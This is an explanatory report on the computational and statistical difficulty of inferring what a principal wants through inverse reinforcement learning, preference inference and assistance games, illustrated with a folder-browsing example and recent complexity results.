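# How hard it is to compute what a principal wants: complexity results for inverse reinforcement learning, preference inference and assistance games

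## What is being inferred, and what does it mean for that to be hard?

An assistant, today usually an AI system, has to work out what the person it acts for wants. That person, called the principal, seldom describes their wants completely, so the assistant has to infer them from the principal's actions, choices or answers to questions. Computer scientists study this task as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which computes a numerical description of the principal's wants that explains their observed behaviour, and as preference inference when the evidence consists of choices or comparisons. In a related model, the assistance game, the principal and the assistant work towards a shared score that only the principal knows.

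Inferring what a principal wants takes computing time, sometimes far more than anyone has. Computational complexity theory provides the tools for measuring how much. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* describes the field as the study of the resources, such as time, space and randomness, that computational problems require. Its theorems apply to exactly stated problems, so researchers first have to define "wanting" and "behaving" exactly.

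### A person in a folder tree

In a simple example, a principal clicks through folders on a computer while an assistant watches. The top folder contains two others, Finance and Travel. Finance contains Taxes and Invoices, and Travel contains Tickets and Photos. The principal wants something in Taxes. The assistant sees the clicks and could help by opening the right folder itself, if it knew which one that was.

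The usual way to formalise this is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. The states here are the folders the principal might have open, and the actions are opening a subfolder or going back up one level. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each other state. Every click works in this example, so they are all 0 or 1. If the mouse slipped one time in fifty, the probabilities for a click would be 0.98 and 0.02. Finally, a reward function assigns numbers to states and actions to represent what the principal wants. In this example, arriving in Taxes adds 10 to the total reward and ends the session, and every click subtracts 1.

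A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Ordinary planning starts from a reward function and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. IRL instead starts from a policy, or a sample of the behaviour it produced, and looks for a reward function that would account for that behaviour.

To connect the two, one needs the value of an action. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the total reward the principal can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing as well as possible from then on:

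$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $P$ the transition probability and $\gamma$ a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. The example has no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$, and nothing follows the end of a session. From the top folder, opening Finance has a value of 8, which is the reward of 10 minus 2 for the two clicks. Opening Travel has a value of 6, because the principal must then go back up and start again.

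A perfectly rational principal would always open Finance. Real people slip, get distracted and misremember where things are, and the most common model of this is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the principal picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the principal gets closer to always choosing the best one. These probabilities depend on the actions' values only through their differences. In the example the difference is 2, so with $\beta = 1$ the odds of Finance over Travel are $e^2$ to 1, a probability of about 0.88. With $\beta = 3$ the probability is above 0.99.

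If an assistant assumes this model is correct, it can use Bayes' rule to infer the target from clicks. Suppose it starts with even odds that the target is Taxes or Photos. A click on Finance has probability 0.88 if the target is Taxes and 0.12 if it is Photos, so after one such click the assistant should assign probability 0.88 to Taxes.

The assistant also has to act, but unlike the principal, it cannot see the target folder, which is part of the full state. Its decision problem is therefore a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see part of the state. The assistant keeps a probability for each possible target, called its belief, updates it after every click, and uses it to choose actions. Jumping straight to Taxes saves a click if Taxes is the target and is a nuisance otherwise.

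### Three obstacles

Suppose first that the principal never makes a mistake and goes to Taxes every time. Opening Photos might be worth 0 or 3 to them. Going to Taxes is best in both cases, so the assistant will see the same clicks however long it watches, and a faster computer would only let it list the two candidate reward functions sooner. This ambiguity does no harm until somebody locks the Taxes folder. Then going to Photos is worth the two clicks if opening it is worth 3, but not if it is worth 0, and the evidence does not determine which value is correct.

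If the principal is noisy again, with $\beta = 1$, and the assistant sees a single click on Finance, there is still a 12% chance that the target is Photos and the click was a mistake. The only problem here is that the assistant has seen too little. If the principal keeps the same target over several sessions, each further opening click on Finance multiplies the odds for Taxes by about 7.4, so after three opening clicks in total they are about 400 to 1.

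A slightly larger example shows the remaining obstacle. Imagine 300 files, with at most three in each folder and shortcuts that let a file appear in several folders. The principal either wants a file or does not. They open a folder only if they want at least one file in it, and flag a folder for clearing out only if it contains at least one file they don't want. Suppose that, after long observation, exactly one list of wanted files fits everything the assistant has recorded. The evidence now determines the answer, but the assistant still has to find that list among $2^{300}$ candidates, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. It can easily check any one candidate by going through the record entry by entry. Complexity theory deals with the kind of problem that remains, which is whether there is a quick way to find the right list for every possible record.

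Distinguishing these obstacles matters because they have different remedies. The locked folder requires a different kind of evidence, such as the principal's answer to a question, while the single click requires waiting for more observations. The 300 files require a better algorithm, or a principal whose wants have more structure to exploit.

### How complexity theory sorts problems

The modern idea of a quick algorithm goes back to 1965, when Jack Edmonds had found a way to pair up the points of a network but had no word for what made it better than listing every possible pairing. Recht (2026) recounts in *Galactus the Devourer* that Edmonds tried "efficient" and then preferred "good". A problem is now conventionally called tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows as a polynomial in the input size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that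 are tractable in this sense. Trying all $2^n$ lists of wanted files does not take polynomial time, because each added file doubles the work.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" comes with a solution that a computer can check in polynomial time. The folder puzzle is in NP when phrased as "does any list of wanted files fit this record?" *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can verify such a group, called a clique, once they have it, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

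A reduction shows that problem B is at least as hard as problem A. It is a fast translation $f$ that turns every instance $x$ of A into an instance $f(x)$ of B with the same answer, so a fast method for B gives a fast method for A. The standard problem to reduce from is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or", as in "$x$ or not-$y$ or $z$". The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables to true or false makes every clause true.

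The folder puzzle shows how a reduction works. Each variable $x$ becomes two files, one standing for $x$ and the other for not-$x$. In the record, the principal opened a folder holding just those two files, so they want at least one of them, and flagged another folder holding the same two, so there is at least one they don't want. They therefore want exactly one of the pair, just as exactly one of $x$ and not-$x$ is true. For each clause, the principal also opened a folder containing the three matching files. A list of wants fits this record exactly when the corresponding setting of the variables satisfies the formula. With $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the translation uses $2n$ files and $2n + m$ entries, so it is fast, and a quick method for every folder puzzle would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

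Since every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT, the folder puzzle is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and so not tractable unless P = NP. A problem that is both NP-hard and in NP is NP-complete. Tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, and if any one of them is tractable, all of them are. The folder puzzle is hard because its rules of behaviour allow wants and observations to be linked in arbitrary ways. Under a different model of the principal, inference about the same files and folders could be easy.

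Two larger classes matter for assistants that plan. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical one has the form "is there a first move such that, whatever happens next, there is a second move such that…", and so on for many rounds. The tree of possibilities is exponentially large, but a computer can explore it one branch at a time and reuse the memory. The hardest problems in the class are called PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem would make P equal to NP as well as to PSPACE. NEXP contains PSPACE, and its problems may have solutions that are exponentially long and take exponential time to check, such as a table that lists what to do after every possible history of observations. An NEXP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not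 P equals NP, because some problems that can be solved in exponential time provably cannot be solved in polynomial time.

All of these are statements about the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, then no fast algorithm handles every instance of it, but most instances may still be easy. Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) even says that algorithms for satisfiability are now so good that people rarely meet an unsolvable instance of such problems unless they look for one. A principal who is tidying folders is not trying to construct a hard instance, so an NP-hardness theorem for intent inference is weak evidence that an assistant will get stuck in ordinary use. The theorem does rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to work for every principal the model allows, which may matter to someone who wants to rely on an assistant in unusual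 situations.

Theorists have two standard ways to look for positive results about a hard problem. One is to find a feature of the input that stays small in practice. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time $f(k) \cdot n^c$, where $k$ is the chosen feature, $c$ is a constant and $f$ can grow arbitrarily fast. With $n = 1000$ folders and a principal with $k = 10$ goals, an algorithm that needs $2^k \cdot n$ steps takes about a million, while one that needs $n^k$ steps takes $10^{30}$. Both running times are polynomial in $n$ when $k$ is fixed, but only the first meets the definition, because its exponent of $n$ doesn't depend on $k$.

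The other is to accept an answer that is good but may not be the best. The approximation ratio of a method is the fraction of the best achievable value that it is guaranteed to reach. For 3-SAT, if each clause has three different variables, setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average, and there are quick methods that always do at least as well. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a larger fraction unless P = NP. When the aim is to minimize something, the ratio is stated as a multiple of the minimum instead. Suppose the assistant must monitor at least one end of every shortcut between two folders, and wants to monitor as few folders as possible. This problem is known as vertex cover. The assistant can repeatedly pick a shortcut with neither end monitored and monitor both ends. The shortcuts it picks share no folders,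 so any solution has to include at least one folder from each, and the method never uses more than twice the minimum.

### The assumptions in December 2026

Most of the hardness results on inferring intent assume that P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. On 3 December 2026, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that he did not expect a person or machine to prove it in his lifetime. The reasons for believing it are partly sociological. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) cites the long failure to find a fast algorithm for satisfiability, and describes a second reason as more compelling, which is that a single such algorithm would make every problem in NP easy.

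The closest anyone has come is a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P versus NP for computations that use only addition and multiplication. Anthropic proved it in November 2026, and OpenAI published a proof the same day. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this leaves P versus NP open because such computations may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and the proof offers no technique for handling the full power of a general computer. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the result raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%.

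Aaronson's figure had been 97% until October, when the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, turned out to be false. ETH held that there is some constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with $n$ variables. It therefore excluded even algorithms slower than polynomial time but faster than exponential time, which P ≠ NP allows. The best algorithm as of August 2026 seemed to support ETH. According to the problem tracker entry *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, it took about $1.307^n$ steps, which is far fewer than $2^n$ but still exponential.

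On 26 October OpenAI announced a refutation. Its algorithm, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, decides satisfiability for clauses of any fixed length in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

where $m$ is the number of clauses. The exponent still grows with $n$, but more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$, which is what ETH had ruled out. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which said that for long enough clauses nothing substantially beats $2^n$, implies ETH and so falls with it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reached the same conclusion independently, with an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. (The notation $2^{o(n)}$ means exactly this slower-than-exponential growth.) Both results have computer-checked proofs, and within about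 a month Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary one of 18 pages, which Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes.

The consequences for theorems about intent depend on what each theorem assumed. A proof that an inference problem is NP-hard means the same as before, because the new running time is still far above any polynomial. But we can no longer take NP-hardness for 3-SAT, or for a close relative, as a sign that the time must be fully exponential. The new algorithm applies directly to the folder puzzle, which is already a 3-SAT formula with one variable per file.

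Many other problems gain nothing from being translated into 3-SAT. Computational Complexity points out that the best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly $2^n$ steps, because the translation creates too many new variables. If a translation turns $n$ folders into $n^2$ variables, an algorithm slightly subexponential in $n^2$ is slower than trying all $2^n$ possibilities.

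Theorems that assumed ETH or SETH are in a weaker position because their proofs now start from a false premise. Their conclusions may still be true, but they need another argument. For example, ETH was used to prove that finding a clique of size $k$ among $n$ people cannot take much less than $n^k$ steps, even if the running time may include an extra factor that is any function of $k$. Results like this were a main source of evidence that certain problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. The usual alternative is W[1]-hardness, which rests on a separate conjecture that clique is not fixed-parameter tractable. ETH would have implied that conjecture, so refuting ETH removes one reason to believe it but does not contradict it.

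In practice, hardly anything has changed. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm only does exhaustive search on inputs with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique used to solve satisfiability problems in practice.

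Limits on approximation have become firmer. Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) listed the unique games conjecture among the assumptions nobody could be completely confident of. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to distinguish systems of simple constraints in which almost all can be satisfied at once from systems in which almost none can. The claim that no polynomial-time method for vertex cover can guarantee a factor below 2 depended on it. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved the conjecture and released a computer-checked proof in October 2026. The simple method of monitoring both ends of a shortcut therefore gives essentially the best guarantee available in polynomial time, unless P = NP.

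## When can a reward function be computed quickly from behaviour?

Unlike the folder puzzle, the textbook version of IRL is easy to solve. In that version, every state and transition probability is listed, and the assistant knows what the principal does in each state. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) showed that finding a reward function can then be written as a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

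### Optimal behaviour as a set of inequalities

Suppose there are $n$ states and $k$ actions, and the reward depends only on the state. Let $r$ be the list of the $n$ rewards, and let $V$ be the list of values, where the value of a state is the total discounted reward the principal can expect from there on. $P_\pi$ is the table of transition probabilities when the principal follows their policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ is the table when they take action $a$ in every state. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next:

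$$V = r + \gamma P_\pi V, \quad \text{so} \quad V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when the principal could not gain by changing the action in any state. The current state pays the same reward whichever action they take, so only the value of the next state matters, and the condition is $P_\pi V \ge P_a V$. Substituting for $V$ gives

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

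The assistant knows everything that multiplies $r$, so these are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, one for each state and each action the principal did not choose there. A linear program maximizes a linear quantity subject to such inequalities. A world with 1000 states and 5 actions gives 4000 inequalities in 1000 unknowns, which is a routine size for a linear program.

A principal can stay in their current folder, A or B, or move to the other, with a discount factor of 0.9. They leave A for B and then stay there. The value of B satisfies $V(B) = r(B) + 0.9\,V(B)$, so it is $10\,r(B)$, and the value of A is $r(A) + 9\,r(B)$. Leaving A is optimal if $10\,r(B) \ge r(A) + 9\,r(B)$, which simplifies to $r(B) \ge r(A)$. Staying in B is optimal under the same condition. So the assistant learns only that the reward in B is at least as high as the reward in A. Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for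 B fit this behaviour, and so do −50 and −49.

Rewards of 0 for both A and B also fit, as a zero reward fits any policy, because all policies then earn the same. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) therefore call finding a single fitting reward trivial in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* For some behaviour, the only rewards that fit are ones under which all policies earn the same. If the principal moved back and forth between A and B forever, for example, the inequalities would hold only for $r(A) = r(B)$.

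Ng and Russell therefore add a criterion for choosing among the rewards that fit. As Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it, the program maximizes the margin by which the principal's action beats the next best one, summed over all states, minus a penalty $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute rewards. With rewards capped between −1 and 1, the two-folder program maximizes

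$$2\,(r(B) - r(A)) - \lambda\,(|r(A)| + |r(B)|)$$

If $\lambda$ is below 2, the answer is −1 for A and 1 for B. If it is above 2, the answer is zero for both. The programmer picks $\lambda$, and in this case that choice determines whether the assistant concludes that the principal cares about B at all.

### All the rewards that fit

More recent theory avoids this arbitrary choice by describing every reward that fits, known as the feasible set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit formula for it in tasks with a fixed number of steps. With discounting, and with rewards that may depend on the action as well as the state, the formula is

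$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - L(s,a)$$

A reward fits the principal's behaviour exactly when it can be built from some function $V$ of the state and some losses $L(s,a)$ that are zero for the actions the principal takes and nonnegative for the others. Many choices of $L$ fit because we can't tell from behaviour how much worse an unused action would have been, which is the earlier ambiguity about Photos.

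The freedom in $V$ is known as reward shaping. Along a path through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the discounted shaping terms add up to

$$[V(s_0) - \gamma V(s_1)] + \gamma\,[V(s_1) - \gamma V(s_2)] + \dots = V(s_0)$$

because everything after $V(s_0)$ cancels. Every policy that starts in $s_0$ gains the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

Adding a shaping term to a reward has no effect on optimal behaviour, but it can make the reward look very strange. In the two-folder example, set $V(A) = 0$ and $V(B) = 10$. The shaping term is then $-9$ for moving from A to B, $1$ for each step spent in B, and $10$ for going back to A. These numbers might suggest that the principal badly wants to leave B. But starting from A, the term's discounted total is $-9 + 0.9 \times 10 = 0$ for moving to B and staying there, and it is also 0 for a single round trip or for never moving.

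If the principal makes mistakes, the frequency of those mistakes determines $L$. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) analyses a close relative of noisy rationality in which the principal maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness. In this report's notation, the rewards that fit are exactly those with $L(s,a) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \pi(a \mid s)$, so only the shaping remains undetermined. In the earlier click example, with $\beta = 1$, the probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 give losses of about 0.13 and 2.13, and their difference of 2 is the true advantage of Finance over Travel. This calculation requires knowing $\beta$. Belomestny and colleagues use a least-squares rule to pick one of the remaining rewards, which makes the answer unique, but the choice is a convention and gives no evidence about the principal.

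The linear structure also remains when the principal is imperfect in an unspecified way, provided someone can limit how imperfect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only that each observed person falls short of the best possible total by at most a declared amount. For example, suppose totals are multiplied by $1 - \gamma = 0.1$ to put them on the scale of a single step. A principal who goes from A to B and stays there then earns $0.1\,r(A) + 0.9\,r(B)$, while staying in A would earn $r(A)$. If the principal falls short by at most 0.09, A can be worth up to 0.1 more than B, whereas if the principal were optimal, A could not be worth more than B.

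Each person observed adds another such constraint, and the feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy all of them, so more data can only shrink it. Kim and colleagues prove that observing imperfect people can identify the rewards that fit an optimal person, even if none of them is close to optimal, as long as their mistakes are varied enough to rule out the wrong rewards. They also construct cases where this works but two standard methods, which fit a single noise model or a ranking to all the data, stay wrong by a fixed amount. The guarantee depends on the declared limits, because the constraints may exclude the true reward if someone performs worse than declared.

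### How many observations it takes

So far the assistant has known the policy and the transition probabilities. Metelli and colleagues ask how many observations it needs if it has to estimate both. They let it pick any state and action, see one randomly drawn next state, and see what the principal would do there. Any method that is guaranteed to estimate the feasible set well needs a number of such queries of at least the order of

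$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2} \left( \log \frac{1}{\delta} + S \right)$$

$H$ is the number of steps in a task, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, and $\delta$ the permitted failure probability. Rewards run from −1 to 1. The permitted error is $\epsilon$, so each reward function in the true set must be within $\epsilon$ everywhere of some reward function in the estimated set, and vice versa. Sampling every state and action equally often is enough to reach this bound, up to logarithmic factors.

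With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives about 4 billion queries, ignoring constant factors. Doubling the number of states nearly quadruples that. The extra $S$ in the brackets appears because getting the whole feasible set right requires estimating the average of every possible $V$ over the next states, and hence the full distribution over $S$ next states. Planning for one known reward requires that average for only one value function. Nearly all the queries go towards learning the transitions. In the folder tree, where the transitions are known, seeing the principal act once in each state at each step would be enough if they always took the same action there.

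Natural restrictions on the reward can make estimation much less stable. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, as in the linear program above, and the principal chooses an action that leads to the better of two outcomes slightly more often than the alternative does. A small error can make the assistant estimate that the action leads to that outcome slightly less often than the alternative. The estimated set then contains only rewards that rank the two outcomes equally or in the wrong order. Metelli and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that arbitrarily small estimation errors can shift the set by a fixed amount.

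Komanduru and Honorio avoid the problem by assuming that some reward makes the principal's action better than all the others by a fixed margin. The number of observations their method needs grows as $n^2 \log(nk)$ divided by the square of the margin, so it increases without bound as the margin shrinks to zero.

An assistant usually can't question the principal in any state it likes. Zhao and colleagues study learning from a fixed set of recordings, and find methods that use a polynomial number of episodes and polynomial computing time. The number of episodes also depends on how well the recordings cover the situations that matter. Their method deliberately underestimates the reward wherever there is little data, so that a planner using the result doesn't favour actions nobody has tried. This principle comes from ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), the task of finding a good policy for a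 given reward. They conclude that, in the episodes and computing time it needs, IRL is "not much harder than standard RL" for worlds with a manageable number of states.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a guarantee that needs less data for noisy principals whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. The error in predicting behaviour falls as $1/n$ with $n$ recorded sessions, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ in earlier guarantees. Cutting the error to a hundredth therefore takes about 100 times as many sessions instead of 10,000 times as many.

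They also found that two ways of fitting the reward differ in how hard they are to compute. The first finds the reward under which the recorded behaviour falls least short of the best noisy policy. This problem is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a false optimum. The second finds the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. Both give the same answer with unlimited data, but the second problem is not convex in general when transitions are random, and it's unclear whether it is tractable.

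### Large worlds

Ordinary reinforcement learning handles very large state spaces by assuming structure. In a linear MDP, rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features of the state and action, and the data needed to find a good policy depend on $d$ and not on the number of states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that even with this structure, an assistant learning the feasible set needs, in the worst case, at least as many observations of the principal as there are states.

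Their proof carries over to an example with folders. Suppose there are a million folders, and the principal either keeps or deletes each one. Keeping a folder has an unknown reward $\theta$, the same for every folder, and deleting one has reward 0. If the principal keeps every folder, any $\theta$ of at least 0 fits. If they keep all but one, only $\theta = 0$ fits, because the kept folders rule out negative values and the deleted one rules out positive values. To tell these two cases apart, the assistant has to look at all million folders.

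This is a defect of the feasible set more than of IRL. A principal who keeps 999,999 folders out of a million obviously likes keeping folders. Lazzati and colleagues propose to measure how badly a reward fits:

$$\text{misfit}(r) = J^*(r) - J^{\pi}(r)$$

$J^*(r)$ is the highest total reward that any policy can earn under $r$, and $J^\pi(r)$ is what the principal's own policy earns. If every folder is equally likely to come up, $\theta = 1$ has a misfit of only one millionth for the principal who deleted one folder. An assistant can then check whether a candidate reward's misfit is below some threshold. In linear MDPs, the number of transition samples this check needs depends on the number of features, the number of steps and the required accuracy, but not on the number of states.

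To calculate the misfit, however, the assistant has to find $J^*(r)$ by solving the principal's planning problem. With all states listed, planning takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number can be enormous. A computer with 300 files, each either open or closed, has $2^{300}$ states, although its description fits on a few pages. Even 30 files give about a billion states and a linear program with a billion unknowns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) describes a method that avoids repeated planning by inverting one large matrix, which takes time proportional to $S^{2.4}$ for $S$ states. This comes to about 16 million steps for 1000 states and $5 \times 10^{21}$ for $2^{30}$ states.

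If states are continuous, like the position of a robot arm, the linear program has infinitely many unknowns and constraints. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) makes it finite by restricting the unknown functions to combinations of chosen features and enforcing only a random sample of the constraints. The result is nearly optimal with high probability, within the limits of what those features can represent.

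### Hardness inherited from planning

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that when a world is described by yes-or-no variables and rules for how actions change them, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any sequence of actions reaches a given goal. Checking whether a reward function explains a principal's behaviour is at least as hard. Suppose the principal can quit immediately for a reward of 0, and does. A reward function that gives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else explains this choice exactly when no sequence of actions reaches the goal, so a quick way of checking rewards would also solve the planning problem quickly. With a suitable fixed reward for quitting, the same argument works for a principal who can't see the whole state, because planning a fixed number of steps ahead is then PSPACE-complete even if all states are listed.

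Finding some reward is still easy in these worlds. A reward of 1 for whatever the principal does and 0 for anything else makes the principal optimal, and computing it requires no planning. But this reward contains no information about what the principal is trying to reach, so it is of little use to an assistant that has to do more than copy. Testing a reward that describes goals is hard.

A problem that is too hard for the assistant is probably also too hard for the principal. If nobody can compute the optimal policy, the principal is unlikely to be following it, so inequalities that assume exactly optimal behaviour are a poor model of the principal. Letting the principal fall short of the optimum by a stated amount makes the model more realistic, but the assistant still needs an estimate of the highest achievable total reward to check that the behaviour is within that amount.

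Some structural assumptions reduce the data needed without making planning fast. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) reviews such results for worlds where the optimal values are linear in known features. The lower bounds it reviews, one of them exponential, assume a randomized version of ETH, which is also false, so they need a new proof.

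Inverse optimization gives the most precise account of how inference depends on planning. Suppose the principal selects files for a backup disk of limited capacity. The list $x$ has a one for each file selected and a zero for each file left out, $d$ lists how much each file is worth to the principal, and the principal wants to maximize the total $d^\top x$. This is a mixed-integer linear optimization problem, in which the constraints are linear and some quantities must be whole numbers. In the inverse problem, the assistant sees the selection $x^0$, has a prior guess $c$ about the files' worth, and looks for the $d$ closest to $c$ that makes $x^0$ optimal.

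Bulut and Ralphs (2021) prove in *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* that deciding whether any $d$ within a given distance of $c$ makes $x^0$ optimal is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, a "no" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, as a "yes" answer does in NP. Here the evidence is a short list of alternative selections whose weighted average is better than $x^0$ for every $d$ in range. A "yes" has no known short proof, because $x^0$ has to match or beat every selection that fits on the disk. Like NP-complete problems, coNP-complete problems are not tractable unless P = NP.

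Checking a single exact guess at the principal's values is already this hard. Suppose the guess is that each file is worth its size, except for one archive that fills the whole disk and is worth half a unit less than its size. The principal backs up only the archive. This is optimal unless some set of the other files fills the disk exactly, and deciding whether such a set exists is NP-complete. But the problem is hard only if the sizes are numbers with many digits. Bulut and Ralphs cite algorithms by Huang for the inverse version of this packing problem that run in time polynomial in the sizes themselves, so it can be solved quickly for a disk measured in whole gigabytes.

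This kind of inference is easy when planning is easy. Ahuja and Orlin proved in 2001 that if an optimization problem is tractable for every linear objective, its inverse is tractable too, with distance from the initial guess measured by the largest change in any entry or by the sum of the changes. One practical method alternates between guessing and planning. Bulut and Ralphs give an example in which the observed choice is the pair (0, 3), and the initial guess is that the two quantities are worth 2 and −1 per unit. Under that guess (3, 0) is the best choice, so the method requires (0, 3) to be worth at least as much as (3, 0). The closest values that satisfy this requirement are 0.5 and 0.5, but they make (3, 1) better than (0, 3). After the method adds that comparison, the closest values are 0.4 and 0.6, and it stops because no allowed pair beats (0, 3).

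Each round of the algorithm solves one planning problem and one linear program. Bulut and Ralphs show that a linear objective can be inferred in polynomial time if each call to a planning subroutine counts as one step, even when planning is NP-hard. Inferring the objective is therefore not much harder than planning with it.

That guarantee doesn't extend to problems where something other than the reward is unknown. Finding the best central location in a network is tractable, but Cai and colleagues proved in 1999 that it is NP-hard to adjust the network's data so that a given location becomes the best one. An assistant faces this kind of problem if it knows the principal's goal but not what options they had.

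Rewards that depend on history are another exception. A principal might want Invoices opened only after Taxes. Researchers represent such preferences with a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks what has happened and assigns rewards based on it. Suppose files arrive in an order the principal doesn't control, and the principal accepts some sequences and rejects others, which involves no planning. Finding the smallest machine that reproduces these decisions is the same as finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of labelled strings, which E. Mark Gold proved NP-hard in 1978.

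## Can more data or more computing power settle ambiguous intent?

An assistant can't tell a noisy principal's reward from the same reward plus a shaping term, however many sessions it records. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states this as a general theorem. A faster computer doesn't help either, because the assistant can already describe every reward that fits the data.

### What a second environment adds

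The assistant can learn more by watching the same principal under different conditions. In the two-folder example, a shaping term of −9 for moving from A to B, 1 for each step spent in B and 10 for going back had no effect on behaviour. Suppose the link between the folders becomes unreliable and a move works only half the time, but the rewards stay attached to the same actions. A principal who keeps trying to reach B now loses 9 on every attempt, and the term's expected total is about −8.2, compared with 0 for staying in A. The term now affects which actions are worth taking, so the principal's behaviour can reveal whether it is part of their reward.

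In this example, the only shaping terms consistent with both environments are constants. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the general result that two environments with suitably different dynamics determine the reward up to a constant. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh) studies an assistant that acts for a person in one task after another. Whenever the assistant surprises the person by doing worse than they would have, the person demonstrates what they wanted. The aim is to keep the number of surprises small.

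These results assume that the assistant knows how the principal turns wants into actions. Even with a correct model of the principal's bias, the assistant may be unable to work out what the principal would do without that bias. Hyperbolic discounting, a common model of impatience, divides a reward that is $t$ steps away by $1 + t$. Suppose a session has two steps, and the principal has one of two possible rewards. The second differs from the first in that the reward for opening Taxes is 5 lower and the reward for everything the principal can do once there is 10 higher. When deciding whether to open Taxes, the impatient principal counts the 10 as 5, so the changes cancel and the clicks are the same under both rewards. A more patient version of the same person, who discounts by 0.9 per step, counts the 10 as 9, so opening Taxes is worth 4 more under the second reward. The assistant can't tell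 from the clicks which reward the principal has. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that every reward has such a counterpart when the two versions of the person weigh the next step differently.

### Wants and mistakes

The ambiguity gets much worse if the assistant doesn't know how the principal makes decisions. Suppose a principal starts every session by opening Travel, then goes back up and opens Finance and Taxes. They may want Taxes and have a bad habit of opening Travel first, in which case the assistant should open Taxes for them. They may enjoy looking at Travel first, in which case the assistant should leave them alone. Or they may hate Taxes but be very bad at avoiding it, in which case the assistant should lock the folder.

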